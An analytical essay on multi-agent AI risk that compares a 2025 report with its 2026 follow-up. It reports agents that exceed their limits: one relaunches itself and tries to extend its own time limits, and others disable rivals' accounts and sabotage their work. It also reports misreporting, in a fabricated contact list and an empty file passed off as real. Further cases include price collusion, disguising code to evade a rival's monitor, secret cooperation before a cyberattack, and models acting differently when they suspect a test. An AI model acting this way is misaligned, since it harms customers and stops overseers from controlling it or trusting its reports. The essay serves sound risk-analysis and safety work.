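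To measure conformity, testers ask an agent a factual question and show it made-up answers from its peers. They compare its accuracy with and without these answers, and vary how many peers agree to find how much agreement makes it abandon a correct answer. Including correct peer answers would also be sensible, since an agent that never changes its answer works poorly in a team too. To test a whole group, testers can plant an agent that argues strongly for a particular strategy, then count how often the others challenge the strategy and how often they merely elaborate on it. They can then change the speaking order or appoint a devil's advocate to see whether the group's procedure contributes to the conformity.

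In the test for theory of mind, each agent writes down before every action what it expects the others to do, and a monitor compares these forecasts with what happens. In the games console example, the stock agent might predict a price cut just before the pricing agent raises prices. Reid and colleagues base the test on *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), in which Logan Cross and colleagues designed agents that form hypotheses about other agents' strategies in plain language, score them by how well they predict behaviour, and refine the best ones. That system was built to make agents better at modelling others, and writing forecasts during a test may have a similar effect by leading agents to take the others into account when they otherwise would not. The tested system could then coordinate better than the deployed one, unless the deployed agents also write forecasts.

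Mixed motives only become visible over time, so researchers often study them through games. In GovSim (2024), a simulation framework by Piatti and colleagues, five LLM agents share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture and discuss its management each month. Each agent has to balance its own use of the resource against preserving it. Testers can measure how long the group sustains the resource and whether its agreements are Pareto efficient, meaning no agent could do better without another doing worse.

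Reid and colleagues warn that behaviour in such games may not carry over to a business. For the two retail agents with clashing targets, they propose simulating several months of purchasing and tracking each agent's target alongside the company's profit. The warning sign is a rise in split orders and "critical" labels while both agents continue to meet their targets. This test seems more useful than a general cooperativeness score because it measures the harm the company wants to avoid.

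### Impact and ageing benchmarks

Most of these tests estimate how often something goes wrong. Risk analysis also covers impact, but the report offers only its list of guiding questions for assessing it. It recommends asking these questions separately about the organisation, individuals and society. In the retail case, for instance, the company loses money and customers cannot get what they want.

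Severity depends on context, as Reid and colleagues argue, but so does likelihood, and they provide methods for estimating it. Their supply chain example even includes a way to measure impact, by inserting an error and adding up the costs. An organisation could do the same for other failure modes, at least where the harm is financial.

The benchmarks that the report names are MMLU for broad knowledge, GSM8K for school-level mathematics and HumanEval for short programming tasks. Leading models now get nearly everything in them right, so the scores can't distinguish between those models or reveal where they are weak. Reid and colleagues had warned against treating high scores as proof of robust reasoning, and their three-step method does not depend on these tests. A company's own set of difficult charts may remain informative for longer.

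### Models that suspect a test

A more serious problem is that models increasingly suspect when they are being tested. If they behave differently as a result, a simulation's results may not hold in real use, however realistic its business details are. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

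A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act differently as a result. Anthropic has tried to identify cases where it does by examining the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Those figures do not measure whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, which a risk analyst needs to know.

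One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated on the task fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. If cheating rates differed by the same ratios between an obvious test and real use, the right safety factor would be about 1.1 for the older model and almost 5 for the newer one. An organisation that updated its model but kept the old safety factor could then get its risk estimate badly wrong. The experiment covered one artificial task and took a couple of days, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight.

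Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and correct and incorrect explanations had opposite effects. For these models, a safety factor above 1 would have exaggerated the risk. Multiplying by *n* assumes that the tester knows the direction of the error, which is no longer a safe assumption.

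More realistic tests help somewhat. AISI built a test environment that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. Models in this environment considered the possibility of a test substantially less often than in Petri, the open-source framework it was based on. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and deployment. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend combining different kinds of evidence.

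However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. That makes it riskier to rely on the final stage to catch what the simulations missed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, conducted after AISI's security incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the real people affected were part of a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

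## How later evidence and the 2026 follow-up revised the analysis

The four authors and Dustin Venini wrote a follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, dated 10 August 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also commissioned this report, and released it as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute, a government body. Unlike the 2025 report, the follow-up covers agents with different owners, and it gives much more space to ways to address each risk.

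### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues now sort deployments into three tiers, according to the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as in the 2025 report. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, as sellers might in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, possibly without either side knowing who owns the other.

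The payroll agent in the new-employee case could belong to any tier. If the company runs it alongside the HR and IT agents, the system is under singular governance. If a contractor runs it under agreed terms, the system is federated. If it also answers messages from unknown agents on the internet, it operates in an open environment.

A system can change tier without its owner noticing. Suppose an insurer builds a claims agent to deal with human customers, and some customers start sending their own agents instead. The insurer has changed nothing, but its claims agent now interacts with agents the insurer does not control and has never tested.

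The tier determines who can apply controls. A single owner can apply every control itself. In a federated system, some controls must come from the participants' agreement or shared infrastructure. In an open environment, an organisation can restrict its agent to a narrow job, or it can adopt voluntary standards and deal with others that do the same. The second option depends on identity and reputation systems that are still largely immature.

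### From risk factors to controls

The follow-up also separates causes from failures, which the 2025 list had mixed. A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure mode more likely, such as letting agents pass each other free-form text, and a consequence is the harm that results from the failure. Prevention controls act before a failure, and recovery controls detect it and limit the harm. Foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, support both, and assurance activities check that the controls work.

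One risk factor in the 2025 factory example is that nobody checks the system's output against the overall task. The failure is the cascade that follows the misread chart, and the consequence is the wasted millions. Checking the forecast against past sales would be a prevention control. A limit that stopped unusually large orders would be a recovery control, because the error would already have reached a second agent.

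This is far more detailed than the mitigation advice in the 2025 report, where Reid and colleagues offered a few general principles. The main one was to control what an agent can do rather than what it thinks. Companies do this with staff, and even a manager who is an excellent strategist may need the board's approval for some decisions. They illustrated the need for limits with The AI Scientist, an experimental research agent that its developers had barely isolated from the rest of the computer. In one run it repeatedly relaunched itself until someone intervened, and when some experiments exceeded their time limit, it tried to extend the limit.

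Limits on each agent are less effective once agents can ask each other to act on their behalf. The follow-up calls one such problem the "confused deputy". For example, an HR agent that isn't allowed to open accounts asks the IT agent to open one, and the IT agent assumes that someone has approved the request. Both agents have stayed within their own permissions. The suggested remedy is to recheck the original authority at every sensitive step.

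Human approval has limits too, because agents can produce requests faster than people can review them. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to see how many the reviewer catches. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, about one in five real errors of a similar kind probably gets through.

The authors recommend structured handoffs more often than any other control. In these, agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. In the power cut example, a field for the load a substation can safely carry would have been much clearer than the word "stable". But a form can only check that an answer has the right format. The factory's false figure of 105,000 would have been accepted in a field for units, so structured handoffs also need a plausibility check.

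The follow-up presents its controls as options for the organisation to choose from. It usually gives no measurement of how much a control reduces failures, so a risk manager still has to test whether the control is worth its cost.

### What became of the six failure modes

| Failure mode in 2025 | Treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Remains a failure mode |
| Inter-agent communication failures | Remains a failure mode |
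| Deficient theory of mind | Becomes part of the explanation of communication failures |
| Monoculture collapse | Becomes a risk factor for "false consensus" and for cascades |
| Conformity bias | Becomes a risk factor for "false consensus" and for cascades |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Becomes a risk factor at the federated tier |

The evidence for cascades now includes a 2025 study by Barrak, who tested a pipeline in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. According to Reid and colleagues' account of the study, a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This suggests that adding a critic is a poor substitute for having a reliable planner.

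The follow-up merged theory of mind failures into communication failures because agents often misunderstand each other when they fail to model what the other knows or needs. It cites the study by Cemri and colleagues, in which roughly a third of failures came from poor coordination between agents. The merged category fits the substation example well but the games console example less well, since the stock and pricing agents exchanged no message that could have gone wrong. An organisation that looks for this failure only in message logs could therefore miss it.

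"False consensus" means a group agrees on a wrong answer. Monoculture and conformity are two causes of it, and treating them that way removes some of the double counting in the original list.

For monoculture, the follow-up relies on *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which studied more than 350 models. The follow-up reports that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure comes from one set of 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced 33% agreement. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, agreement was only 42%, but random choice would have produced about 13%. Agreement therefore exceeded chance by more in the larger set than in the smaller one.

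Random choice is a weak baseline because, as Jo's work on monoculture suggests, unrelated models could still choose the same tempting wrong answers. But Kim and colleagues also found that errors were more similar among models from the same company and among models with the same architecture, and tempting answers alone don't easily explain either pattern. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A company that upgrades all its agents may therefore get fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be less independent.

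The same study simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, the expected share would have been 0.75²⁰, about 0.3%, so using many models clearly did not produce many independent opinions. Some overlap is reasonable, since the firms were filling the same job and some applicants would have suited it badly.

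Shared errors also affect the LLM judges that the 2025 report recommended for reading agents' messages. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A judge from another supplier may reduce this problem but not remove it.

The treatment of mixed motives is the most questionable change. In the follow-up, an "organisation" in the federated tier can be a division or even a team, so the two retail agents with clashing targets could fall there if separate departments govern them. But if one manager controls both agents, the system is under singular governance, and the agents' targets can clash just as badly. A system owner who reads only the chapter on singular governance would find little warning of this.

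### Drift and leakage

The follow-up adds many failure modes, most of which apply to agents with different owners. Two of the new failure modes for agents with the same owner are particularly relevant to the original report.

Shared-understanding drift occurs when agents working in the same environment gradually lose track of the facts or of what they were asked to do. Each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has, but more and more of that information comes from other agents.

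The main example comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 addresses, and did not report that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed. The four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real, and each lost more than eight working hours.

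The group included models from different companies, so diversity did not prevent the failure. A record of each file's creator and source might have prevented it. The case does not quite fit the definition of drift, because Reid and colleagues say that drift has no initial error and this episode began with one. They describe it as a cascade that turned into drift. It is less clear whether agents often drift without such a trigger.

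Context leakage occurs when an agent reveals information it handles for one person or department in its work for another. For example, an HR agent might mention an employee's medical leave to the finance agent while explaining a change in pay. The 2025 report warned about this in its discussion chapter, outside the list of six. The follow-up attributes the problem partly to training, since developers mostly train models to talk to one user at a time. It cites an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarised meetings between several people and leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it.

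### Were unreliable agents the right thing to worry about?

The 2025 report stressed unreliability over deception. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published three days after the follow-up, describes experiments that help test that choice.

The first kind of experiment supports it. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were each known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because they did not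 pool what they knew.

Agents were also too trusting. In another test, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent could have identified the liar from contradictions between the reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

The pricing experiment is harder to describe as unreliability, because the agents pursued their targets effectively, at their customers' expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, gave them the same wholesale price and told them to maximise their own profits. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even with no way to talk, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

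In a third experiment, agents with the same owner had conflicting goals. Three copies of the same model were each told to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon treated each other as saboteurs and responded with sabotage of their own. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. In one run, an agent planned to label its software as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring program would leave it alone.

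Newer models ended the conflict in a truce more often. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended this way, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. But Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, so a high truce rate does not mean that little damage occurred.

These runs also weaken the case for moving mixed motives to the federated tier. The agents were identical and did not serve separate companies, but conflicting instructions still gave them mixed motives. Anthropic modelled the test on behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

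Hammond and colleagues had predicted that better models would coordinate more easily but might fight or collude more. The evidence on coordination partly supports them. When Anthropic had swarms of 80 agents build a computer game, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, though mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real sharing of files. The evidence on conflict is mixed, since the most capable model made peace most often but could also do harm quickly.

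None of these experiments directly refutes the 2025 judgement, which concerned deception of the people in charge. The agents in the software conflict deceived one another while trying to follow human instructions. A more serious challenge came in July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents inside OpenAI cooperated without the company's knowledge before a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident does not fit the 2025 list well because the list's one category for competent agents assumes that their goals partly conflict, but these agents helped each other towards something their owner did not want.

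One incident at a leading AI developer is weak evidence about office agents with limited permissions. The 2025 report's emphasis still seems reasonable for those agents, because agents that cannot pool the facts four people would hold will cause many ordinary failures. That emphasis was too narrow for organisations that give capable agents broad access to their computers. The follow-up covers more of the risks these organisations face, including secret signalling between agents and groups that develop goals or abilities no member has. But it discusses such groups mainly as a problem for open environments, whereas the OpenAI agents all belonged to one company.

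### How much coordination is there to go wrong?

Reid and colleagues' own consultations raise the strongest practical doubt about the whole analysis. They spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services companies and start-ups that supply agents, and found that, as of mid-2026, organisations had many agents but rarely designed them to work together. The main exception was coding tools that split a task among temporary helper agents.

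Most internal agents helped individual employees, who could check the results. Customer-facing agents had narrow jobs and strict limits. When a company linked several agents, one typically passed a customer's query to a specialist and then stopped. The specialist received the full original request, and often only one agent was active at a time. This left little room for misunderstanding and almost none for groupthink or rivalry. If most deployments look like this, a company might reasonably spend its effort on making each agent reliable.

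The consultations were small, with only ten people thanked for them in the follow-up. The follow-up also suggests that ambitious systems were rare because risk assessors would not approve agents whose possible actions nobody could list in advance. That caution may not last if competitors begin to profit from such systems.

Agents can affect each other without anyone planning it. Two employees' assistants may edit the same document or calendar, and coding agents may change the same files. In AI Village, an empty file made the false contact list seem more credible, and Anthropic's three rival agents encountered each other because they were working on the same machine. A company's agents may also interact with its customers' agents. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an AI agent to make purchases for them.

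This reply means that counting deliberate connections between agents is a poor way to estimate exposure. A company would learn more by listing the files, accounts and systems that more than one agent can change, and the places where an outside agent could pose as a customer. Still, not every company's agents pose a serious multi-agent risk. The agents in both experiments had far more freedom than one that answers questions about insurance claims.

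### What stayed the same

The follow-up keeps the 2025 report's central advice to test the whole system in stages, not just its parts. Reid and colleagues also suggest deliberately corrupting messages or making an agent unavailable to see whether the system contains the fault or spreads it.

The 2026 follow-up says a "wide validity gap" remains between tests before deployment and what happens afterwards. Realistic tests of many agents can cost too much to run, so testers simplify their simulations, which makes the results less informative about the real system.

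The gap widens when agents have different owners. A company can run its own agents in a sandbox, but it cannot copy a supplier's agent whose design it has never seen. The authors propose joint tests in a shared environment or, failing that, tests against imitation counterparties. These imitations are only as good as the company's guesses about the real agents. In an open environment, even a good test may go out of date within months as new agents arrive and others change their strategies.

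Data from real failures would help show which simulations to trust, but it remains scarce. Public databases mostly record harms that have already become news. Companies still have no common place to report the smaller failures they find and fix themselves.
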